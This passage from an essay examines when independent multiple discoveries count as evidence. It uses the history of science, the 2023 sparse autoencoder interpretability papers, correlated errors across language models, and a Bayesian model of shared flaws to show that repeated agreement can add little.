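Defenders of multiples can answer that no two discoveries match in every detail and that they don't need to. Merton himself wrote of "similar discoveries". Newton and Leibniz used different notation and justified their methods differently, but a mathematician could solve the same problems with either version. That is similar enough when the question is whether someone else would have made the discovery if one of them had not.

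Loose descriptions are less satisfactory when a multiple discovery is supposed to be evidence. Almost any two findings match if they are described loosely enough, and the looser the description, the less surprising the match. Many people might say that nature's forces are connected, for many reasons, but they are far less likely to arrive by accident at the claim that a given amount of work always produces a given amount of heat. For the same reason, the agreement on task vectors supports only the finding that the two teams shared, not either team's way of extracting the vector.

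The lists also depend on the discoverers' word that they worked independently, and honest people can be wrong about this. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which someone remembers an idea, forgets where it came from and believes it is new. The statistician W. Allen Wallis and his co-author numbered the tables in their textbook by the page they appear on, and a reader wrote to say that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office. He did not recall opening it, but he thought he might have seen the system there, forgotten it and reinvented it.

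### Independent errors

Merton thought that multiple discoveries help to confirm a finding, and he quotes a letter in which the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton had given the reason. Hamilton had learned that others already knew one of his results, and he wrote that "the voice which is heard by two at once appears to be more real" and was no ringing in sick ears. This is a good argument against errors peculiar to one person, but not against shared errors, such as a false story that two neighbours believe because they read the same newspaper.

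Merton allowed for this in a parenthesis, where he noted that researchers had on occasion reached errors independently. In 2018 the chemist Jeffrey Seeman gave such cases a name, multiple simultaneous independent errors, and sorted them into five types:

1. Researchers misinterpret experimental data or computed results.
2. They misjudge the value of someone else's results or conclusions.
3. They expect to achieve an experimental result and are wrong.
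4. They ignore or leave out relevant earlier work.
5. They fail because nobody has yet conceived the idea they need.

Seeman also divides both discoveries and errors into those that grow directly out of existing knowledge and those that involve a leap beyond it. So what Merton said about true ideas also applies to false ones, because accumulated knowledge can put a mistake within everyone's reach.

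Ferrocene, an orange compound of iron and carbon rings, is a clear example of the first type. According to IYCr2014's *An accidental molecule*, a page from the International Year of Crystallography, two groups made it independently while looking for something else. Both knew that it contained one iron atom and two rings of five carbon atoms, and both proposed the same wrong structure, in which the iron sits between the rings and bonds to one carbon atom in each. The case also involves the fifth type, because chemists were used to bonds between two atoms and had no established idea of a metal atom bonding to a whole ring. X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays, showed that the iron lies between two parallel rings like the filling of a sandwich. *Wrong but seminal* (Seeman and Cantrill, 2016) treats the mistaken paper as a rare case of an error that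 opened up a new field.

The correct structure was also a multiple discovery. In 1952, a Harvard group around Geoffrey Wilkinson and Robert Woodward proposed the sandwich structure, and so did Ernst Otto Fischer in Munich. Since chemists had earlier also agreed independently on the wrong structure, nobody could have identified the right one just by counting teams. The X-ray measurements made it possible to distinguish them, because the results would have been different if the first structure had been correct.

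The fourth type is less dramatic and probably more common. Chemists long credited James Armit and Robert Robinson, who wrote in 1925, with the idea that six shared electrons make benzene so stable, but Ernest Crocker had published it in 1922. Many authors failed to cite Crocker, though probably often because they copied one another's references.

In the 1840s the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately realized that an unseen planet would explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Others looked near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune, a celebrated multiple discovery. Le Verrier later applied the same method to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet closer to the Sun, which he called Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it. During the solar eclipse of 1878, two American astronomers at different sites, James Watson and Lewis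 Swift, both announced that they had found such an object. They had probably mistaken ordinary stars for Vulcan, which they hoped to see. The planet did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity.

Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how often convergence goes with truth, mainly because they leave out ideas that turned out to be false. They include Neptune, for example, but not Vulcan. Suppose there are 100 true ideas and 100 false ones, all equally tempting, and two teams independently adopt 40 of each. Later tests expose the false ideas, and textbooks drop them. A sociologist who then compiles a list of multiples finds 40 true ones and no false ones. From that list, independent discoverers would seem to be always right, even though convergence was equally common among true and false ideas, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Measuring the real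 ratio would require following true and false ideas from the start, including failures that were never published, and counting how often each kind attracts a second discoverer.

### What was within reach

If Merton's explanation is right, a multiple discovery is good evidence that people with the same background knowledge, working on the same problem, could reach the idea. Whether the idea is also likely to be true depends on how well tested that knowledge is. In a mature field, most shared knowledge has survived many tests, and what follows from it is usually sound. In a young field, researchers may share little more than a promising hypothesis, as the two SAE teams of 2023 shared the superposition hypothesis. Even if the shared knowledge is sound, it already supports the first team's result, so the second team's result mainly rules out errors specific to the first team, such as a bug in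 its code.

A recent case from computer science shows unusually clearly the difference between a result being within reach and being true. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation within a day. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives $n$ variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations can take $2^n$ attempts. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that the worst-case time is exponential, meaning that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

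Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. Like OpenAI's algorithm, it also counts all the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. At each company, an internal model found the result, which suggests that by late 2026 the refutation was within reach of the leading laboratories' models.

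The second discovery was not needed as evidence that the hypothesis is false, because both companies had put their results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The simpler proofs helped people understand the result, but the machine-checked proof had already settled it. People still have to check that the statement the computer verified is the one they care about. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

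Szeider also calculated when OpenAI's algorithm begins to do better than trying every combination. For the version that reaches the bound in the main theorem, the input must have at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the separate conditions), far more than any computer can store. No number of teams could have confirmed the result by running the algorithm on examples. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can run their methods as often as they like, but they have no such checker.

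## Checking whether the discoveries were independent

Interpretability researchers have no proof checker, so they have to judge a second discovery partly by what the two teams had in common. "Independent" usually means that neither team copied the other, but both could still have picked up the same mistake from a shared source. Readers can often find out from the published record if they read the acknowledgements and footnotes as carefully as the results.

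### How to trace a method's ancestry

Tracing takes four steps:

1. Compare dates, citations and acknowledgements. Include blog posts and preprints, because formal publication can come a year later. Note which earlier works both teams cite, whether they cite each other, and whom they thank.
2. List the people, training programmes and funders that the teams share. A supervisor, or someone who comments on a draft, can carry an idea from one team to another without leaving a citation.
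3. List the models, datasets, code and measures of success that they share.
4. Take each shared item in turn, suppose that the method does not work, and ask whether the item could still have given both teams a good result.

If two teams use the same scoring program, it can make a meaningless direction look readable in both sets of results. A shared funder can't do this, though it can explain why the teams chose the same problem. Dates and acknowledgements therefore mostly help establish whether the teams arrived at the method independently, while checking for shared data and measures helps establish whether their errors were independent.

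A missing citation is weak evidence that a discovery was independent. W. Allen Wallis, for example, probably had the handbook containing his table-numbering system in his office and did not remember it. Acknowledgements are better evidence because they record contacts that the authors had no reason to invent.

### Where the sparse autoencoders of 2023 came from

Huben and colleagues released their SAE paper in September 2023, ahead of its conference publication the next year, and Anthropic released its own on 4 October. Their shared history starts with Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied superposition in small artificial networks. It proposed three strategies for dealing with it, which were to train models without superposition, to find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or to combine the two. The paper described the second strategy as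 a "relatively standard" problem of sparse coding, also called dictionary learning, which represents data as combinations of a few items from a long list. The expected difficulty was size, since for a large model the calculation might start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of word fragments.

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tried a very simple version of this. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial activations from feature directions they had chosen and trained an SAE on those activations. The SAE recovered the directions, which slightly surprised the researchers because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. The results on a small language model were less clear, and SAEs of different sizes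 often learned quite different features. They published quickly so that others could build on the work.

The Conjecture researchers cite Anthropic's results as their motivation and thank Trenton Bricken for comments. Bricken was the first to implement SAEs in Anthropic's project and argued for using them. By June 2023, members of both teams had repeated Conjecture's experiment on artificial data. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post from that month, presents one replication and mentions another by Bricken. Anthropic credits Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben, all members of the other team, with partial replications of Conjecture's work.

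The participants' accounts of this history differ slightly. Anthropic writes that the other group "independently investigated" SAEs "in response to Toy Models", and calls its own approach similar to Conjecture's. It also credits Sharkey's group with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. The member of Huben's team who called the overlap a form of replication wrote that both teams had followed the lead of Conjecture's report, but did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Sharkey, who supervised Huben's team and co-wrote its paper, later said that both papers used the report's method or a slight modification of it.

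These accounts are compatible. The teams ran separate projects, but both started from *Toy Models* and knew about Conjecture's experiment months before they published. It is fair to say that they worked independently, but not that they came up with the idea independently. The case looks more like one line of research that split than like the separate discoveries on Merton's lists.

Anthropic did have a reason of its own for settling on dictionary learning. Its researchers had also tried to build models without superposition, and Anthropic explains why they gave up. Consider a neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts perfectly when that feature is present and guesses among three words otherwise. If it responds to two, the model always guesses between two words.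 The average prediction errors, measured by the usual training loss, are

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln 2 \approx 0.69 .$$

Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features, even though there is no superposition. Experiments with very sparse networks gave the same result. This was separate evidence against one of the alternatives, and it did not depend on Conjecture's work. But ruling out a rival strategy does not show that the remaining one works.

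Sharkey estimates that Conjecture's report brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have arrived at SAEs anyway. That makes the contact with Conjecture less important and *Toy Models* more important as a common source, because it had already shown everyone where to look.

### Shared people, data and measures

The acknowledgements show that the teams read each other's work before publication. Huben and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on an earlier version. Anthropic thanks four of the other paper's five authors for detailed comments. Both teams also thank Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing, OpenAI researchers who had helped develop the scoring method that both papers use. Such exchanges can remove errors, but they also make it harder for the teams to reach different conclusions.

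Funding is less of a concern because it could hardly have changed what an SAE found. Huben and colleagues list grants from Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund, which both support work on risks from AI, and help from the MATS training programme. Anthropic names no outside funder. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field, *Mechanistic?* (2024), MATS has been a key entry point for interpretability researchers from outside machine learning since 2021, and effective altruist charities have given millions in grants for such work. This support helps explain why so many people were working on the same problem.

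The shared materials are a greater concern. Both teams collected their activations using text from the Pile, a large public collection. An SAE may pick out distinctive kinds of writing in a collection whether or not the language model uses the distinction. For example, Anthropic studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. This shows that the SAE has found Arabic script, but doesn't by itself show that the model uses the feature.

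Both teams checked for this by removing a feature and measuring how the model's predictions changed. When Anthropic's researchers removed the Arabic feature while the model was running, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. Huben and colleagues removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, and the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as one would expect from words like "let's". An SAE is trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output, so the shared text can't easily explain these results. But the results cover only a few features, and both teams picked examples that were easy to study.

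The sparsity penalty, which both teams used, could also mislead them both. Sharkey later pointed out that it should make an SAE systematically understate how active its features are. A reader replied with a small example. Suppose that an SAE has one feature and has to reproduce the number 2. It chooses its answer $x$ to minimise

$$(x-2)^2 + |x| .$$

For positive $x$ the slope is $2(x-2) + 1$, which is zero at $x = 1.5$. The SAE outputs 1.5 even though it could have output 2. Two teams using this loss will both get values that are too low, and comparing their results will not reveal the mistake. The same penalty also pushes any SAE towards features that are rarely active, so the teams' agreement that features are sparse adds little evidence.

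However, the teams did not inherit every mistake. In their report, Conjecture's researchers had divided the penalty by the number of candidate features, which made good settings harder to find as SAEs grew. Sharkey recalls that Logan Smith noticed the problem while working with Huben's team. Conjecture's code was private, so the June 2023 replication had included new code for others to test and extend. A team that rebuilds a method may find errors that it would have copied if it had reused the original code.

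The most worrying thing the two teams shared is the readability score, which both adapted from an OpenAI procedure. A language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of what the feature responds to. A model then sees only the explanation and predicts how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. It tests the explanation, because a wrong one will usually predict badly, but it doesn't test whether the feature reflects anything the network learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. If so, both teams could have gotten good scores from a method that reveals nothing about what their networks learned.

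### Differences that reduce shared error

The papers also differ in many ways:

| | Huben and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | One MLP layer |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, both public | One-layer model trained for the study |
| Training data for the SAE | 5–50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
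| Comparisons | Neurons, random directions, two standard decompositions | Neurons, a model with shuffled weights |
| Readability judged by | GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 | Claude, and a person scoring blind |
| Causal tests | Patching or removing features | Removing features or fixing them at high values |

The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results, while an MLP layer is a block of ordinary neurons. Activations in Anthropic's MLP layer can't be negative, but those in the residual stream can. If SAEs produced readable features only because of that restriction, Huben's team should not have found such features in the residual stream. A defect in the Pythia models could not have affected a model that Anthropic trained itself. These differences rule out explanations that depend on one model or one type of activation.

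Anthropic studied a model with only one layer, and took the other team's results from deeper models as a reason to think that its own findings would generalise. This inference is reasonable, but it does not address the text, penalty and scoring procedure that the two teams shared.

The choice between tied and untied weights adds much less independence. An SAE has an encoder, which detects features, and a decoder, which uses their directions to rebuild the activations. Huben and colleagues tied the weights so that both used the same directions, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very similar to, the one that defines it. Anthropic let the directions differ and found that this helped the encoder distinguish similar features. But both versions minimise the same kind of loss, so the same data can produce misleading results in both. Huben's team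 also tried SAEs on MLP layers and kept more working features when the weights were untied. This result is more useful because it agrees with Anthropic's on this narrow point, in a different model.

The differences in evaluation are more informative, because the method could have failed some of the tests. Huben and colleagues compared SAE features with directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two standard ways of splitting data into components. The SAE features had much better readability scores in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but by layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. A measure biased toward SAEs in every layer would not have produced this pattern, although one biased toward them only in early layers could have.

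Huben's team also tested whether features cause behaviour, using a method that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the features. They gave the model sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They then replaced feature values with those from the same sentence with a different name, and counted how many replacements it took to bring the model's output close to its output for the other sentence. SAE features needed fewer replacements than principal components did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the dictionary without the sparsity penalty, so it came at least partly from sparsity.

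Anthropic put more effort into measuring readability. Jermyn scored 412 samples of activity from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. In another test, Claude used an explanation of each feature or neuron to predict which words it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This test is stronger evidence than another readability score would be, because the SAE was not trained on those effects.

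Anthropic's researchers also shuffled the weights of their model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's features responded to single words, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. This control helps test whether readable features come from training, but the researchers judged the result by looking at the features. Comparing automated scores for the original and shuffled models would have tested the measure that both teams relied on.

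On balance, the overlap is better evidence than the common origin alone would suggest. It makes it unlikely that readable SAE features depend on a single model, a single layer type or one team's programming error. It is much weaker evidence that these are the features the networks use, because neither team had a measure that tested this for most of its features.

### Rediscovery by a separate community

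In other cases, researchers rediscover a method because they don't know it exists. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how two communities came to study language models side by side. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the academic field concerned with computers and human language. Its members were publishing analyses of neural language models by 2016 and started their own workshop in 2018. The other, the mechanistic interpretability community, began with a study of image models at OpenAI in 2020 and turned to language models in 2021. Many people from outside NLP joined it because they worried about risks from AI.

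Mechanistic researchers and NLP researchers read different work. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, where many NLP researchers never saw it. Popular reading lists for newcomers often began with work from 2021 or 2022. When mechanistic researchers started to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing existing tools. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report the mechanistic researchers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms offered a deeper understanding of how models behave. They think the dispute eventually led both communities to re-examine their methods.

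The history of a method is easy to get wrong, as happened with activation patching, the technique of copying a value from one run of a model into another. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, traced it to a paper published that year by Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. The dates show that the 2020 papers did not borrow from the 2022 one, but they don't show that all three were separate discoveries. Finding out whether Meng's team knew of the earlier work requires checking that team's citations, not Nanda's guide.

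The two papers from 2020 are better candidates for independent discovery, but they may also have a common source. Huben and colleagues, who cite Vig's paper, describe patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, a general method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. If both teams adapted patching from the same part of statistics, the reputation the method already had there may be a good reason to trust it, but that reason doesn't depend on there being two papers.

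Sparse coding has an even longer history in NLP. Anthropic cites earlier work on finding structure in word vectors (or word embeddings), which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Faruqui and colleagues and Arora and colleagues used sparse coding for this, and Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder in a 2018 paper. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model, though they looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions. The SAE teams, who did not claim to have invented the technique, added a search for more features than dimensions and gave superposition as the reason to expect them.

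The older papers are in one respect more independent of Anthropic's paper than Huben's is, because *Toy Models* could not have influenced anyone in 2018. If sparse methods had already found meaningful components in word vectors, enthusiasm for superposition in 2022 can't explain that result. The separation is not complete, since Anthropic thanks Bruno Olshausen, a co-author of Yun's paper who had worked on sparse coding since the 1990s, for detailed comments. But his comments in 2023 could not have changed the older results. Those results also bear less directly on the claim, because a word vector is much simpler than the internal state of a language model. And they share the preference for sparse components, so they can't show that sparsity is the right thing to look for.

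A team that doesn't know about earlier work can't copy its result or be tempted to keep adjusting an experiment until it gives the published answer. In this respect, the team's rediscovery is better evidence. But the team also doesn't know what went wrong the first time, and may repeat the same mistakes.

Probing shows how independent results can share a flaw. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. After probes became widely used in NLP, researchers found that many poorly designed ones appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from a network's learned representations, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount. A powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. If a new team, unaware of this problem, trained a powerful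 probe and got high accuracy, its result would independently agree with the early papers, but the same flaw could explain both. A team that had read the criticism and first tested its probe on a random network would not be independent of the earlier work, but its success would be much stronger evidence that the network had learned to represent the property.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer mechanistic methods, including SAEs, have inherited many objections to probing, such as the lack of causal evidence. This is a fair warning about SAEs in general but slightly unfair to the 2023 papers, since both teams intervened on features and compared their method with something simpler. They left the problem of random networks less settled, even though Anthropic had considered it. Mechanistic researchers have similarly returned to gradient attribution, the basis of many saliency maps. Chris Olah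 had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which other researchers were starting to doubt.

Working separately is most useful when the groups use different methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, several groups concurrently found a relationship between grammar and the attention patterns of language models in 2019. Some looked for correlations, and another used a causal method. A coincidence in the text might create a correlation, but it would be less likely to produce the same result under an intervention. Two groups that both looked for correlations could have been misled by the same coincidence, even if neither knew about the other's work.

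### AI assistants as a common source

Researchers who never meet may now ask the same AI model for ideas, code and comments on their results. Even models from different companies may make similar mistakes. AI assistants therefore belong among the shared materials in any check of independence, although authors do not always report which assistant they used or what for.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

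More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Switching to another company's best model may therefore add less independence than one would hope. Kim and colleagues also found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the models were related, so a check of published information would have missed the connection.

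Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, to people as well as to models. Also, if the answer key contains a mistake, two good models that both give the right answer will be marked as making the same error. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, though probably not agreement as high as 60%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.78 after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. Surprising events make all forecasters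 wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for humans and models alike. The human figures also come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Evidence about research ideas and code is less direct. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. They also cite work by Wu and colleagues, in which a model's code was less varied than its training code. Neither result is about interpretability, but both suggest how two teams could arrive at the same design, or the same bug, without contact. If each team asks an AI assistant how to analyse activations and gets the same plausible but faulty program, their results will agree because of the fault.

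Using models to judge other models' work creates a related problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the rest and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially clear for models from the grading model's own developer. The SAE teams' readability score is less vulnerable because it compares a prediction with a feature's actual activity, not with a model's opinion. But Huben and colleagues note that language models sometimes struggle to recognise patterns that depend on the previous or next token. If Claude and GPT-4 miss the same patterns, both teams will underrate the same features and take their agreement as confirmation.

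A team can reduce the problem by recording which assistant suggested an idea, keeping the prompts, and writing or at least checking the central parts of the analysis without the assistant the other team used. It is better still to test the code on artificial data with a known answer, as Conjecture's researchers did with their SAE. A shared bug could then mislead the team only if it produced the right answer on the artificial data and a wrong one on the real network.

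An AI assistant may also pass one team's idea to another. Suppose a researcher develops a method with the help of an AI company's assistant, and the company's own team publishes the same method first. The researcher may suspect that the idea leaked through the prompts, and the company may deny it. Dates and citations can't settle the disagreement, because such a leak would leave no public trace. Once a computer has checked a mathematical proof, a disagreement like this affects only who deserves credit, but in interpretability it also affects how much the second result counts as evidence.

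## Calculating how much a second discovery adds

According to probability theory, how much a second team's success should raise confidence in a method depends mainly on how likely the second team would be to be misled if the method does not work and the first team was misled. If that is very likely, the second success adds almost nothing, and a third can even lower confidence.

### The rule for combining reports

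Let $W$ be the claim that a method works in some definite sense, for instance that the features it finds reflect what the network learned. Let $R_1$ be the first team's report of success. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(W \mid R_1)}{P(\text{not } W \mid R_1)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(R_1 \mid W)}{P(R_1 \mid \text{not } W)} .$$

The odds after the report (the posterior odds) are the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. When a second team reports success, $R_2$, the likelihood ratio for both reports together is

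$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid W)}{P(R_1 \mid \text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(R_2 \mid R_1, W)}{P(R_2 \mid R_1, \text{not } W)} .$$

The second fraction is conditional on the first success, $R_1$. If the reports are independent given whether $W$ is true, $R_1$ can be removed from it without changing its value. Each report then has its own likelihood ratio, and we can multiply the ratios.

The words "once the truth of $W$ is fixed" matter because one team's success normally makes another's more likely. It raises the probability that the method works, and therefore that the next team will succeed. This connection doesn't prevent us from multiplying the teams' ratios. But suppose we knew that the method did not work. If the first team's success would still make the second team's success more likely, the teams lack independence of error, and multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence.

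### An invented example

Suppose a new method has a 0.30 probability of working, and a team that tries it reports success with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for any interpretability method. The likelihood ratio of one success is $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.7$, which turns prior odds of 3 to 7 into posterior odds of 8 to 7, or a probability of 0.53. If the teams' errors are independent, a second success raises the probability to 0.75 and a third to 0.89.

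Now suppose that the teams may share a flaw, such as a scoring program that gives good marks to meaningless features. If the method does not work, there is a probability $c = 0.2$ that the flaw is present and misleads every team. Otherwise, each team is misled separately with probability $g = 0.125$. The chance that $n$ teams all report success with a method that does not work is then

$$P(n \text{ successes} \mid \text{not } W) = c + (1-c)\,g^{n} .$$

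For one team this is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$, as before, so you couldn't detect the change from a single team's record. For two teams it is 0.2125, compared with 0.09 if their errors were independent. The probability that the method works rises from 0.53 after one success to 0.56 after two, then falls to 0.52 after three.

A third success counts against the method because it is more likely if the method does not work. If the method works, the third team succeeds with probability 0.8, because even a good method sometimes fails in practice. If the method does not work and two teams have nevertheless succeeded, the shared flaw is almost certainly present (probability 0.94) and will mislead the third team as well, so the chance of a third success is about 0.95. After ten successes and no failures, the probability that the method works would fall to 0.19.

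The table shows how the result changes with $c$. In each row, $g$ is adjusted so that a single team is still misled 30% of the time.

| Chance of a shared flaw ($c$) | One success | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
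| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw hardly changes how much the second success adds, but it keeps the probability from rising much above 0.92, however many successes follow. The second success lowers confidence if $c$ exceeds about 0.23, and the third does so if $c$ exceeds about 0.115.

In this model, the method is far more likely to work if two teams succeed and a third fails (probability 0.83) than if all three succeed, because a flaw that misleads every team would have misled the third. This assumes that failures become public. If only successes do, a count of successes is weaker evidence. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (Chikina and Pegden, 2022) shows that many weak successes can even count against a claim when stronger evidence would have been easy to get.

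Confidence falls in the example partly because of two assumptions. The first is that a working method sometimes fails. If it always succeeded, another success could never count against it. The second is that the shared flaw matters only when the method does not work. If the flaw produced apparent successes in either case, a long run of them would bring the probability back to its starting value of 0.30 and no lower. With or without these assumptions, a shared flaw limits how much repeated success can raise confidence. For a real convergence, the safest conclusion is that further successes of the same kind soon add little. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether they would lower confidence.

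### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in archaeology, law and cryptography. In each example, a rare hidden failure makes the evidence agree whatever the truth is.

Their first example is a hypothetical Roman-era pot, dug up in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory tests it for a trace element found in British clay, and the test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests, then falls towards 50% with further positives. An ordinary British pot should sometimes test negative, so a long run of positives suggests that the pot came from one of the unusual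 makers.

For the legal example, Gunn and colleagues took error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick the culprit from a line-up. Witnesses chose the culprit 52% of the time when he was there. When he was absent, 80% still chose someone, which in a line-up of six gives an innocent suspect a 13% chance of being picked. Suppose 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and 90% of witnesses then pick him whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks after five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

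Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that normally tried capital cases with 23 judges. If all the judges condemned a defendant, the court acquitted him. In the line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would make guilt barely more likely than innocence. The comparison is loose. Judges discuss a case with one another, and the Talmud explains the rule by saying that a sentence must be postponed in the hope of finding new points for the defence. But the model shows that such a rule can make statistical sense.

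The cryptographic example is the most useful one for interpretability, because it shows what to do about a shared flaw. Many security systems need large prime numbers and check candidates with the Rabin–Miller test. Each run of the test catches a number that is not prime with a probability of at least 3/4, so after $k$ runs the chance of missing it is at most $4^{-k}$. With 64 runs this is $2^{-128}$, a common target. But the computer's memory can also fail. If a stray particle flips the wrong bit of the program, the test may accept every number. With probability $p_f$ for this fault, the chance of accepting a bad number is

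$$p_f + (1-p_f)\,4^{-k} .$$

This is the formula for the shared flaw, with $p_f$ in place of $c$ and 1/4 in place of $g$. Gunn and colleagues estimate $p_f$ at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for a program that has been in memory for a month. That is more than $2^{80}$ times the target, and no number of further runs can reduce it. Once the shared fault is the main danger, the remedy is to check for that fault, in this case by using memory that detects and corrects flipped bits.

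Gunn and colleagues point out that the drop in confidence is temporary if the test still works a little on the unusual pots. Confidence later climbs towards certainty as weak evidence accumulates. Repetition is useless only when a flaw makes the result completely insensitive to the truth. The readability score that both SAE teams used may come close to having such a flaw, if networks with random weights really do score about as well as trained ones.

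### Robustness and shared assumptions

Philosophers call agreement between methods "robustness". The debate began in 1966 with the population biologist Richard Levins, who worried that a mathematical model's result might depend on its simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a core biological assumption but simplify different things. If the models agree, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

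The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements, experiments and the senses in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). He argued that if $n$ methods fail independently, each with probability $p_0$ of misleading us, the chance that all of them mislead us is $p_0^{\,n}$, which shrinks quickly as methods are added. This is the row with $c = 0$ in the invented example.

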